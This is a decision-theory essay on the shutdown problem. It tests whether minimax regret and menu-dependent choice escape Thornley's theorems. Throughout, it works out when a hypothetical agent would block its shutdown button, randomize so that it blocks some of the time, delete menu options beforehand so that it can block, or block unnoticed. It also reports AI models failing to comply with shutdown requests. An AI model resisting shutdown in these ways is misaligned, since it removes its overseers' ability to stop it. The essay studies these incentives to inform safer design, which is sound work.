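# Minimax Regret and Menu-Dependent Choice as Escapes from the Shutdown Theorems

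## The shutdown theorems and the assumption that preferences ignore the menu

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The problem comes from AI safety, but many of the tools for it come from decision theory, the study of how agents choose under uncertainty. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that make the difficulty precise. Roughly, they show that a useful agent that satisfies a few mild-looking conditions will often try to manipulate its own button, and will sometimes sacrifice part of its goal to do so.

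One of those conditions is that the agent's preference between two options never depends on what else is on its menu, the set of options available to it. Several well-studied decision rules let preferences depend on the menu. Under minimax regret, a popular example, the agent compares each option with the best available one in every way the world might turn out, then picks the option whose worst shortfall is smallest. Adding or removing an option can change which one is best, and so can change the choice. An agent that follows such a rule falls outside the theorems, but it is much harder to determine whether it would leave its shutdown button alone.

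Not every agent raises the problem. Thornley's example of one that doesn't is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, which has no knowledge that people could switch it off and no means of stopping them. Whether it shuts down depends only on what its operators want. The trouble starts with agents that can model their operators and interfere with them, by disabling an off-switch, copying themselves to another server, or making promises and threats. (Talk of what an agent knows or wants is shorthand: Thornley means that the agent acts as if it knew or wanted these things.)

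The problem has some practical relevance to current systems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions of AI agents and gave seven models a way to verify that the requests were genuine. No model complied every time. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions taken from real developers' work. These results bear only loosely on the theorems, because the experiment measured obedience to a request that had already arrived, whereas the theorems concern an agent's incentive to affect whether the request arrives.

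### Trajectories, lotteries and the button

In Thornley's framework, time moves in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the possible next states. A full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories, and its probabilities represent the agent's beliefs. So from the agent's point of view, choosing an action amounts to choosing a lottery.

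Given two lotteries, the agent may strictly prefer one, be indifferent between them, or have a preferential gap. A preferential gap differs from indifference in that slightly improving one lottery can leave the agent still without a preference, whereas an indifferent agent would come to prefer the improved lottery. To link preference to behavior, Thornley assumes that the agent reliably avoids any action that it strictly disprefers to another available action.

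The button enters through what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, in which the agent has three actions:

- Leave: leave the button alone. The agent's probability that a press follows is g.
- Prevent: try to stop a press. The probability falls to f, which is smaller than g.
- Cause: try to bring about a press. The probability rises to h, which is larger than g.

Next, either the button is pressed and the agent shuts down at once, or it isn't pressed and the agent carries on. The three actions change only how likely each outcome is. Manipulating the button uses no resources and doesn't affect what the agent can achieve afterwards if it survives. This is an idealization, which Thornley drops for the Third Theorem, but it isolates the agent's preference between shutting down and carrying on.

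### The First Theorem

The First Theorem has six conditions. In plain words:

- Option Set Independence: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y on one menu, it weakly prefers X to Y on every menu. ("Option set" is Thornley's term for a menu, and "weakly prefers" means prefers or is indifferent.)
- Backward Induction: the agent judges an action now by predicting what it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step.
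- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may still care a great deal whether a press comes.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind moving probability from one part to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
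- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X (and a lower chance of Y) to a lower chance of X.

Given all six, an agent that prefers the outcome without a press will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers the outcome with a press will reliably choose Cause.

The proof is long, but its idea is simple. Let U(Leave) be the lottery the agent expects if it chooses Leave and no press comes, and P(Leave) the lottery it expects if a press does come, with the same pair defined for Prevent and Cause. By Backward Induction, the agent treats Leave as giving P(Leave) with probability g and U(Leave) with probability 1 − g, and likewise for the other two actions. The three U lotteries differ only in which action the agent took at the button, and the two indifference conditions together imply that it doesn't care which action it took. So it is indifferent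 among the three U lotteries, and among the three P lotteries.

Suppose the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down. Combining the trajectories that follow Leave with the lower press probability of Prevent gives a hybrid lottery. The agent prefers this hybrid to the actual Leave lottery by Better Chances, because f is smaller than g. It is indifferent between the hybrid and the actual Prevent lottery, because they differ only in the action taken at the button. It therefore prefers Prevent to Leave by Transitivity. The same reasoning shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause. If f, g and h are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, Prevent gives a 90% chance of carrying on, Leave 70% and Cause 10%, so the agent chooses Prevent. If the agent instead prefers shutting down, these preferences reverse and it chooses Cause.

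Thornley introduces Option Set Independence at the start of the proof to justify talking about preferences without mentioning menus. The proof also relies on it to take comparisons from menus the agent doesn't face and apply the result to its actual menu. At the button, that menu holds three lotteries, and the hybrid isn't one of them. The agent also never chooses between U(Leave) and P(Leave), since the button determines which of them it gets. A menu-dependent agent could prefer the hybrid to Leave if those were the only two options, and still rank Leave above Prevent on the actual menu of three.

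Transitivity links the comparisons. Without it, an agent could prefer the hybrid to Leave and be indifferent between the hybrid and Prevent, but still prefer Leave to Prevent. The proof therefore depends on both conditions, and it is at least logically possible for an agent that violates either one to leave the button alone.

### Why useful agents end up with preferences about the button

The First Theorem applies only where the agent has a preference about whether the button is pressed. An agent indifferent between shutting down and carrying on could satisfy all six conditions and have no reason to touch the button. The Second Theorem shows that a useful agent could only rarely be indifferent in this way.

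This theorem keeps Option Set Independence and Transitivity and adds Completeness, the condition that the agent has no preferential gaps. If such an agent lacks a preference between X and Y, then anything it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and anything it disprefers to one it also disprefers to the other. The proof is short. Completeness implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and Transitivity then carries its preferences from one to the other. Option Set Independence lets the proof combine these comparisons even if the agent would face them on different menus.

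Thornley illustrates the result with an agent whose job is to discover facts. To be useful, it must generally prefer finding more facts to finding fewer, at least among trajectories of the same length. Suppose there are six short trajectories, in which it finds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts, and six long ones with the same yields, making 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. Suppose also that the agent is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one. Since it prefers 3 long to 2 long, and 2 long to 1 long, it must prefer 3 long to 3 short, and 3 short to 1 long. Each short trajectory can therefore match at most one long one, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one length to the other, which gives it a reason to choose Prevent or Cause at a shutdown-influencing state.

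Thornley acknowledges that real agents won't have preferences this tidy. Even without the exact grid, the more finely an agent discriminates among trajectories of the same length, the fewer opportunities it has to be indifferent between trajectories of different lengths.

The Third Theorem addresses the hope that an agent will not manipulate the button because doing so takes time and energy it would rather spend on its goal. Thornley uses a number to measure how far the agent achieves its goal at each step, and assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown. The theorem keeps Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds patience, a willingness to give up some achievement at an earlier step for enough of it later.

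Suppose the fact-discovering agent prefers finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first, which is a weak requirement for usefulness. Suppose also that it sees no value in an extra step that yields nothing, so finding 50 facts, then none, then shutting down is just as good to it as finding 50 facts and shutting down straight away. By Transitivity, it prefers finding no facts, then 101, then shutting down to finding 50 facts and shutting down straight away. It would forgo 50 facts now to keep running long enough to find 101 later, and it could use all the resources that would have gone into those 50 facts to prevent shutdown.

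The general result also covers agents with other attitudes to shutdown. For every trade-off on which the agent is patient in Thornley's sense, it is willing to give up something it values either to prevent shutdown or to cause it. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. The argument explicitly uses transitivity to derive a preference between two trajectories from their relations to a third. Option Set Independence again guarantees that this preference holds on whatever menu the agent faces.

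### What happens to the conditions under scrutiny

Thornley uses the theorems to guide the search for solutions. For each condition, he asks whether one could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, so it's hard to see how it could be useful. Better Chances seems to be a minimum requirement for acting sensibly under uncertainty. Agents could be trained to be averse to manipulating the button, but nobody could be confident that the aversion covered every method (decoys, misleading arguments, enlisting other agents) or was strong enough to hold when a large prize was at stake. The Third Theorem adds to the worry about strength, because patient agents will give up a lot to manipulate the button.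 Thornley is more hopeful about violating Completeness, with agents that have preferential gaps between trajectories of different lengths.

Thornley treats the two conditions of most interest here only briefly and doesn't discuss regret. He grants that one could perhaps train useful agents to violate Transitivity, but given its role in the proof, he finds it hard to see how that would keep them shutdownable. For Option Set Independence, he considers only Stuart Armstrong's proposal to add a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. He says the approach "shows some promise" but notes that earlier work found ways in which such agents fail to be shutdownable.

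A recent critic also leaves this assumption unchallenged. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) restates the six conditions, with Option Set Independence renamed Menu-Independence, and notes that several have opponents. The economist Amartya Sen has challenged menu-independence, and the philosopher Larry Temkin has challenged transitivity. Thorstad says that he won't contest these principles himself.

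His own objection is that a human's request for shutdown gives the agent evidence. An agent that hears one may become more confident that carrying on would end badly, and may come to prefer shutting down. An agent that cares about human preferences may also come to care whether it defied a request, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. This seems a fair reply to anyone who reads the theorems as showing that capable agents will resist shutdown by default. But it relies on the agent having roughly decent goals, and the shutdown button is meant as a safeguard for when it doesn't. Menu dependence would be a different sort of escape, since it concerns the form of the agent's decision rule and could in principle work whatever the agent's goals are.

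### Regret, and how an unused option can change a choice

The standard definition of regret makes the role of the menu explicit. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, start from a menu of feasible options and a set of states of nature. A state of nature is a way the world might be that the agent doesn't control, which is a different thing from the states in Thornley's framework, where "state" means the condition of the environment at a given time. The regret of an option f on a menu M in a state of nature s is

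regret(f, s) = (highest payoff that any option in M yields in s) − (payoff of f in s).

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across all states of nature is smallest. It needs no probabilities, which is much of its appeal to planners. The UK's National Grid uses it, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which network reinforcements to start.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, use a small planning problem to show what can go wrong with minimax regret. A planner can build any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z, but doesn't know which of three scenarios will occur. The cost of a combination is the sum of its projects' costs. Under minimax regret, the planner builds only Y when all three projects are available, but builds both X and Y when Z is unavailable. So whether the planner builds X depends on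 whether Z is available, even though the planner doesn't build Z in either case.

The regrets of the two competing plans show why:

| Plan | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y alone, Z available | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| X and Y, Z available | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Y alone, Z unavailable | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X and Y, Z unavailable | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In scenario C, the cheapest plan is to build Y and Z together. Removing Z makes the best achievable result in that scenario worse by 2, so the regret of every remaining plan there falls by 2. Although its costs haven't changed, the plan of building X and Y now has a lower maximum regret, because its worst case was scenario C. The plan of building Y alone, whose costs also haven't changed, gets no such benefit because it still has a regret of 2 in scenario A.

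This is menu dependence, and it violates Option Set Independence. Minimax regret can also violate Transitivity, in a sense. Anderson and Zachary construct three decisions x, y and z such that minimax regret selects y from the menu of x and y, z from y and z, and x from x and z. This cycle exists only across menus, because within any one menu the rule ranks each option by a single number, its worst regret, and such a ranking can't produce a cycle. Halpern and Leung list transitivity within a fixed menu among the properties of regret rules. The underlying violation is therefore of Option Set Independence, and the cycle results from it.

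So no single preference ranking describes such an agent. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives the example of a player who is indifferent among three of her four actions. If one of the three is removed, she is no longer indifferent between the other two. Describing her requires a choice function, which specifies the options she might choose from each menu. Thornley's proofs move between lotteries without tracking menus, and that step isn't available for an agent of this kind.

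An agent that minimizes regret escapes the theorems only if its rule departs from expected utility. An agent that assigns one probability to each state of nature and minimizes expected regret does not escape. An option's expected regret is the expected value of the best achievable payoff in each state, minus the option's own expected payoff. The first term is the same for every option, so the agent ranks options exactly as an expected utility maximizer would. Anderson and Zachary prove the stronger result that, with at least three options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, and whose preferences between two options ignore the others, is equivalent to maximizing expected payoff under some assignment of probabilities to the states.

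This matters for the shutdown button because Thornley's agent already has the probabilities f, g and h. If it weights its regrets by one set of probabilities, it chooses as it did before. Minimax regret makes a difference only if the agent has no single probability for something outside its control. That could be whether the humans intend to press the button, but not whether the button is pressed, since the agent's action affects that.

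### Three tests for a proposed escape

Violating a condition of the theorems is far from enough to ensure that an agent won't manipulate its shutdown button. Each theorem has the form "if an agent satisfies these conditions, it will behave in this way," so it implies nothing about an agent that fails a condition. Suppose an agent's preferences depend on the menu only when it chooses between paint colors, and it maximizes expected utility in everything else. This agent violates Option Set Independence, but if it prefers to keep running, it will still block its shutdown button at every opportunity. Thornley claims only that a violation is necessary, in the sense that to be sure an agent won't manipulate the button, one must be sure that it violates at least one condition.

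So it makes sense to put three questions to every rule that might offer an escape.

1. Does the rule break a condition of the theorems, and if so which? The answer has to concern the choices that matter at the button, for the reason the paint example illustrates.
2. Does an agent that follows the rule leave the button alone? One has to work this out from the rule itself, for particular payoffs and a particular menu. A tie between Leave and Prevent is only a partial success, because an agent with no preference between them might still pick Prevent. Even a small cost of manipulation could break the tie in favor of Leave, but that depends on the rule.
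3. Does the incentive return in another choice? An agent reaches the button by way of earlier decisions, and some of those may affect which options it will have when it gets there. If its choice at the button depends on the menu, then adding or removing an option beforehand is a way to control that choice. An agent could leave the button alone whenever it faces the standard three actions and still arrange, one step earlier, never to face them.

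## Minimax regret when the agent can block the button

Minimax regret is a natural first candidate for these tests because decision theorists have worked on it for more than seventy years. Halpern and Leung credit the rule to Niehans, in *Zur Preisbildungen bei ungewissen Erwartungen* (1948), and Leonard Savage, in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). The rule chooses the option x from menu M that has the smallest maximum regret across all states of nature s. The regret of x in s is best(M, s) − u(x, s), where u(x, s) is the payoff of x in s and best(M, s) is the highest payoff on the menu in s.

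Soon after, Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) compared minimax regret with other rules for choosing without probabilities by the axioms each satisfies. Puppe and Schlag's *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (2006) later refined his results. In their version, minimax regret shares six axioms with maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst-case payoff. Both rules rank the options on any one menu completely and transitively. Both prefer an option that does better in every state, and neither ranking jumps when payoffs change slightly. Relabeling the states or splitting one state into two identical copies doesn't change either ranking, so the agent can't treat one state as more likely than another. If two options are equally good, both rules rank a coin toss between them at least as high as either option.

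Adding an option can change how minimax regret ranks the existing ones, but only if the new option is better than all of them in some state. Maximin's ranking of the existing options never changes in this way. An option that is worse than an existing one in every state therefore can't affect the ranking under either rule. *Maximin Safety* (2015), a paper on a related rule, concludes that minimax regret can't reproduce the decoy effect, in which an inferior alternative changes people's choices.

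In return, minimax regret has a stronger independence property, which ensures that a risk the agent faces whatever it does never affects its choice. Anderson and Zachary regard this as a large part of its practical appeal. Under maximin, by contrast, the choice can depend on a tiny difference in how bad a single disaster would be under each plan.

In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) treats an agent's violations of menu independence as the behavioral sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that the agent can't express as a single probability.

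### With a single probability distribution

Thornley's agent has no ambiguity of this kind, so for it minimizing expected regret amounts to maximizing expected payoff. In symbols, with p(s) as its probability for state s,

expected regret of x = Σ p(s) × [best(M, s) − u(x, s)] = Σ p(s) × best(M, s) − (expected payoff of x).

The sum on the right is a constant that depends on the menu but not on x.

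Nobody seems to have published an application of minimax regret to the shutdown theorems, so the calculations below start from the standard definitions. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, and loses 2 if it manipulates the button. The two states of nature are that the humans intend to press the button and that they don't. The action Prevent always stops an intended press, and the action Cause always brings about a press.

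| Option | Payoff if they intend to press | Payoff if they don't | Regret if they intend to press | Regret if they don't | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Prevent | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cause | −2 | −2 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

If the agent puts the probability of an intended press at 0.3, the constant is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. The expected payoffs of Leave, Prevent and Cause are 7, 8 and −2, and their expected regrets are 2.4, 1.4 and 11.4. Prevent beats Leave by 1 on either measure. Adding an option might raise the constant, but it would raise both regrets by the same amount, so the gap would stay at 1.

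### Without probabilities

Suppose the agent assigns no probabilities to what the humans intend. Leave then no longer gives it a lottery over trajectories, so strictly speaking it is outside Thornley's framework even before it violates any of his conditions. The rule therefore passes the first test. But the worst regrets in the table are 8 for Leave, 2 for Prevent and 12 for Cause, so the agent chooses Prevent and blocks the button, which fails the second test.

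How much would blocking have to cost before the agent stopped? At a cost of c, Prevent yields 10 − c in both states. Leave's worst regret is then 10 − c, from the case where the humans press, and Prevent's is c, from the case where they wouldn't have. The agent blocks if c is smaller than 10 − c, which means at any cost below 5, or half of what carrying on is worth. (Under maximin it would block at any cost below 10, so minimax regret is at least the milder of the two rules.)

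An expected utility maximizer compares 10 − c with 10(1 − g), where c is the utility it loses by blocking and g is the probability it assigns to an intended press. It blocks if c is below 10g, whereas the regret agent blocks if c is below 5, whatever the value of g. If g is 0.05, the expected utility maximizer blocks only if c is below 0.5. If g is 0.9, it blocks if c is below 9. The regret agent therefore resists more than the expected utility maximizer when a press is unlikely and less when it is likely.

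Minimax regret makes an agent more willing to accept a loss to disable the button while a press still looks unlikely. An agent that disables the button early has no need to resist later. This weakens one possible argument for that trade, which is that resistance does the most harm when the humans are actually reaching for the button.

The threshold of 5 also shows that menu dependence has little effect in this example. An expected utility maximizer who thinks a press is exactly as likely as not would have the same threshold. Cause is not the best option in either state, so deleting it would not change the regrets of the other two options. With two options and two states, comparing worst regrets always gives the same answer as comparing expected payoffs at even odds. An observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell that the agent was minimizing regret.

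Still, the fixed threshold has one advantage. If the humans could impose a penalty for blocking greater than half of what carrying on is worth to the agent, it would leave the button alone whatever it had heard about their plans. To be equally sure about an expected utility maximizer whose beliefs they didn't know, they would need a penalty of nearly the full value of carrying on. But even half is a large penalty, and a patient agent with large plans may value carrying on enormously.

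### If the agent can randomize

Even this modest guarantee disappears if the agent can randomize. Suppose it chooses Leave with probability q and Prevent with probability 1 − q, and averages its regret in each state over the two outcomes. Its regret is then q(10 − c) if the humans intend to press and (1 − q)c if they don't. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = c/10.

When blocking lowers its utility by 2, the agent therefore leaves the button alone one time in five. Its worst-case regret is 1.6, compared with 2 if it always blocked. When blocking lowers utility by 9, an agent that can't randomize wouldn't block at all, but this one blocks one time in ten. If it faced that choice ten times and randomized independently each time, it would have about a 65% chance of blocking at least once. Thornley calls an agent shutdown-averse only if it chooses Prevent deterministically,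 so an agent that randomizes isn't shutdown-averse in his sense when blocking lowers its utility, even though it sometimes blocks the button.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes the standard way to solve minimax regret problems, which is to imagine a game in which an opponent, Nature, chooses the probabilities of the states to maximize the agent's regret. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's choice in it is called a least favorable prior, and the minimax regret rule maximizes expected payoff against that prior. In the button example, c/10 is also the probability that the least favorable prior assigns to an intended press, and blocking breaks even at exactly that probability.

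The randomizing agent therefore acts as if it had a belief about the humans, but this belief depends on how much utility the agent loses by blocking, not on evidence. If blocking loses 6 units of utility instead of 2, the implied probability of a press rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Lim and Park emphasize that a least favorable prior also depends on which options are available. Menu dependence can thus also be understood as a new option changing the probabilities the agent acts on, even though the agent has learned nothing about the world.

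### If the agent knows something about the humans

Few useful agents would be this ignorant. An agent might know that a press is fairly unlikely, but know only that g lies between a and b. There are two ways to apply regret here, and they give different thresholds.

Halpern and Leung define minimax expected regret, under which the agent computes each option's expected regret for every probability in the range and judges the option by the highest figure. Leave's expected regret is highest when g is b, at b(10 − c), and Prevent's is highest when g is a, at (1 − a)c. The agent therefore blocks if the cost is below 10b/(1 − a + b). If a and b are equal, this threshold is the same as the expected utility maximizer's, 10g. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the threshold is 5, as before.

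The other approach treats each possible value of g as a separate state of nature, as statisticians do with unknown parameters. At a given g, Leave yields 10(1 − g) on average and Prevent yields 10 − c, and an option's regret is how far it falls short of the better one. If neither option is better across the whole range, Leave's worst regret is 10b − c and Prevent's is c − 10a. The agent therefore blocks the button if c is below 5(a + b), as it would if g were the midpoint of the range.

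| What the agent knows about g | Cost threshold, expected regret | Cost threshold, each g as a state |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Between 0 and 0.4 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Between 0.7 and 0.9 | 7.5 | 8 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |

The first approach compares the agent's result with what it could have achieved by knowing whether the humans would press, while the second compares it with what the agent could have achieved by knowing only how likely they were to press. The first approach pulls the agent's effective probability from the midpoint of its range toward one half, and the pull is stronger when the range is wider. Vaguer beliefs therefore make an agent that thinks a press unlikely more willing to block. Neither approach gives the agent a reason to leave the button alone that an expected utility maximizer with a suitable g would lack.

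An agent that uses minimax regret also has to update its beliefs, and either it fails to learn or the rule stops being an exception to the shutdown theorems. The obvious way to update a set of probability distributions is to update each one separately. But Lim and Park point out that this doesn't change the set if it contains every distribution and the evidence is possible in every state. An agent that started in complete ignorance could overhear its operators say that they have no plans to use the button today, and its threshold would still be 5. Such an agent wouldn't be very useful, because it couldn't learn from what people tell it about their plans.

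Halpern and Leung's remedy is to weight each distribution by how well it predicted the evidence and multiply expected regrets by these weights. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses, that the humans will certainly press and that they certainly won't, and starts with equal weights. It then sees evidence that is four times as likely under the first hypothesis. The weights become 1 and 1/4, so Leave's weighted regret is 10 − c and Prevent's is c/4, and the agent blocks whenever c is below 8. An expected utility maximizer that started at even odds would now have a g of 0.8 and the same threshold. Halpern and Leung show that if the evidence keeps coming from a stable source, the weights concentrate on the truth and the rule converges to expected utility maximization. The theorems therefore apply again to an agent that learns well enough in this way.

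### If blocking hides the evidence

The standard definition of regret assumes the agent eventually learns which state it was in, or at least judges itself as if it would. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, drops this assumption. On his account, an agent regrets an action only if it learns that some other action would have been better. He cites experiments suggesting that people care whether they will find out what they missed. In one, job recruits negotiating a signing bonus were more willing to accept a low offer when reaching a deal would keep them from learning the value of their best alternative.

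Under Bonanno's definition, an agent that observes only its payoff blocks the button at any cost below 10, twice the usual threshold. Blocking yields 10 − c whether or not the humans meant to press, so the agent never learns that the effort was wasted, and Prevent involves no regret. Leave does involve regret, because a shutdown reveals that the humans intended one. This assumes that a switched-off agent can know something, which is odd. If shutdown revealed nothing to it, neither option would involve regret and the two would tie. A designer should therefore make sure that a regret-based agent finds out afterwards whether its precautions were necessary.

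### What no menu can change

In all these cases, the agent holds back because blocking the button would lower its utility. Thornley's First Theorem assumes that blocking loses no utility, and that assumption strictly limits what menu dependence can do.

Suppose that in every state of nature, Prevent yields at least as much as Leave. Then for any menu M that contains both, and in every state s,

best(M, s) − u(Prevent, s) ≤ best(M, s) − u(Leave, s).

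Prevent's regret is no larger than Leave's in any state, so its worst regret is no larger either. Adding or removing other options can change best(M, s), but that number appears on both sides of the inequality, so the inequality still holds. It also holds if the agent averages regret over states, with one probability distribution or with many. Halpern and Leung call this property monotonicity and include it among the axioms that characterize regret rules.

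If blocking doesn't reduce the agent's utility, Leave can therefore at best tie with Prevent. With only the three standard actions, Leave's worst regret is 10 and Prevent's is 0. A tie requires another option that gives both actions their worst regret in some other state. Suppose the menu also contains a gamble worth 25 if the humans don't intend to press and −20 if they do. Leave and Prevent now both have a worst regret of 15, because both miss out on the 25, and the gamble's worst regret is 30. The agent no longer prefers Prevent to Leave, but minimax regret still permits it to choose Prevent. If blocking does reduce the agent's utility, Leave does better than Prevent when the humans don't intend to press, and a third option can then make the agent prefer Leave.

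The argument depends on an assumption about states of nature that Thornley's framework doesn't supply. He specifies how probable a press is after each action, say 0.1 after Prevent and 0.3 after Leave. Those figures don't determine whether the presses that follow Prevent would also have happened after Leave. If blocking stops two thirds of the intended presses and never causes a new one, then Prevent is at least as good as Leave in every state, and the limit applies.

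But perhaps the attempt to block sometimes alarms people who would otherwise have left the agent running. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the humans intend to press and blocking works, a 0.1 chance that they don't intend to press but blocking provokes them into it, and a 0.6 chance that no press comes either way. The probability of a press is still 0.1 if the agent blocks and 0.3 if it doesn't, so an expected utility maximizer treats this case the same as the previous one, but the change makes a large difference to minimax regret. If blocking doesn't reduce the agent's payoff, Leave and Prevent both have a worst regret of 10, without any additional option. If blocking reduces the payoff by 1, an expected utility maximizer still blocks, with an expected payoff of 8 against 7. The minimax regret agent leaves the button alone, because its worst regret is 9 if it does and 11 if it blocks.

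This is the best result for minimax regret so far. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the result holds even if the chance of backlash is one in a million. But ignoring probabilities also makes the result fragile, because it depends on a single scenario. Anderson and Zachary warn that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. If the agent's list of states omits the backlash, the agent blocks the button. If the agent can randomize, it blocks the button 45% of the time even when the backlash is on the list. A capable agent could also look for a way to block the button unnoticed, which would remove the backlash from the list.

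## An added option reverses the choice, and the agent can edit its menu first

Adding an option to the menu can keep the agent from blocking the button, much as the chance of a backlash did. In the earlier example, the agent gets 10 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, and loses 2 if it blocks the button. With only the three standard actions, it blocks. Suppose it could also start a risky project, which yields 20 if the humans don't intend to press and −5 if they do, because a shutdown would interrupt the work halfway.

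| Option | Payoff if they intend to press | Payoff if they don't | Regret if they intend to press | Regret if they don't | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Prevent | 8 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Risky project | −5 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The agent now leaves the button alone, even though it never starts the project. (Cause is worse than Prevent in both states, so it never has the smallest regret, and the tables here omit it.)

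The project raises the best achievable payoff only in the state where the humans don't intend to press. Leave and Prevent both have their worst regret there, and blocking only lowers the payoff by 2 in that state. The agent therefore acts as though no press were coming. This works whenever blocking lowers the payoff by between 0 and 5, which covers every case in which the agent would otherwise have blocked despite the loss.

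An extra option can also do harm. Suppose blocking the button reduces the agent's payoff by 7, so that Prevent yields 3 whether or not the humans intend to press it. The agent leaves the button alone, because the worst regret is 3 for Leave and 7 for Prevent. If the agent can also hand over its work to a successor, which yields 12 if the humans intend to press and −5 if they don't, the worst regrets become 12 for Leave, 9 for Prevent and 15 for the handover. The agent now blocks the button, even though it never uses the handover. This is worrying because a designer might well add such an option to make shutdowns go more smoothly.

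Reversals like these are easy to produce. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is strictly the best on its menu in some state, adding one suitable option can make it the minimax regret choice. The added option should do far better than anything else in that state and badly in every other state. On the original menu, Leave is best when the humans don't intend to press and Prevent is best when they do, so whoever controls the menu can bring about either choice. Anderson and Zachary worry that firms could game a public planner by proposing artificial options. They note that measuring regret against the median payoff on the menu, instead of the best, is less open to this manipulation. But on a menu this small, adding an option can also shift the median enough to change the choice. An agent using median regret would choose Prevent when only Leave and Prevent are available, and Leave once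 the project is added.

Keeping a tempting project permanently on the menu could protect the button only if the agent were unable to combine the project with blocking. If the agent could block the button and then run the project in safety, it would do so, because it would get 18 either way and its worst regret would be only 2. This is a serious restriction, since many valuable projects would go better with the button disabled.

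This particular project also fails if the agent can randomize. The agent would then block 52% of the time, start the project 48% of the time and never choose Leave, which brings its worst regret down to 6.24. A project with a much worse downside avoids this problem. If an interruption caused a loss of 100 instead of 5, the randomizing agent would choose Leave 98% of the time, start the project 2% of the time and never block.

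### Deleting the project first

Suppose that one step before it reaches the button, the agent can pay a fee to delete the project from its menu, say by closing the account that would fund it. Under backward induction, it predicts that if it keeps the project, it will leave the button alone. If it deletes the project, it will face the original menu and block. With a fee of 1, the comparison looks like this:

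| Action now | What the agent predicts | Payoff if they intend to press | Payoff if they don't | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the project | It will leave the button alone | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Delete the project | It will block the button | 7 | 7 | 3 |

So the agent deletes the project and then blocks the button. In general, keeping the project has a worst regret of 8 minus the fee, and deleting it has a worst regret of 2 plus the fee, so the agent pays any fee below 3. The fee adds to the 2 the agent loses by blocking, which brings the limit on what it will give up to block to 5, the same as if the project had never existed.

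The project protected the button because the agent could still have started it there. One step earlier, the agent predicts that it never will, so the payoff of 20 isn't among the results it compares. (This isn't a money pump, in which an agent pays repeatedly and ends up where it began. The agent pays once and gets what it paid for.)

The agent may not even have to give anything up to change its menu. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, gives an example with three options that yield (2, 2), (4, 1) and (−1, 5) in two states. Minimax regret picks the first from all three, but picks the second if the third is missing. Now let the decision maker first choose between taking the third option and moving on to the other two. It moves on, intending to take the first, but then takes the second because the third is no longer available. Similarly,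 if the agent had to accept or turn down the project before it reached the button, it would turn the project down and then block. The protection works only if the project is still available when the agent could block.

Editing the menu can also help the humans. In the handover example, an agent that uses backward induction predicts that if it keeps the handover, it will block the button and get 3 either way, and that if it deletes the handover, it will leave the button alone. It would give up any amount below 2 to delete the handover. An agent that can edit its menu at little loss therefore behaves again as if it had only Leave and Prevent, whether the extra option had led it to leave the button alone or to block it.

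### Keeping to a plan

A resolute agent doesn't predict its later choices. It compares whole plans at the start, picks one and sticks to it. With a fee of 1, it has five plans to consider:

| Plan | Payoff if they intend to press | Payoff if they don't | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the project, leave the button alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the project, block the button | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Keep the project and start it | −5 | 20 | 13 |
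| Delete the project, leave the button alone | −1 | 9 | 11 |
| Delete the project, block the button | 7 | 7 | 13 |

The best plan is to keep the project and leave the button alone, so the protection holds.

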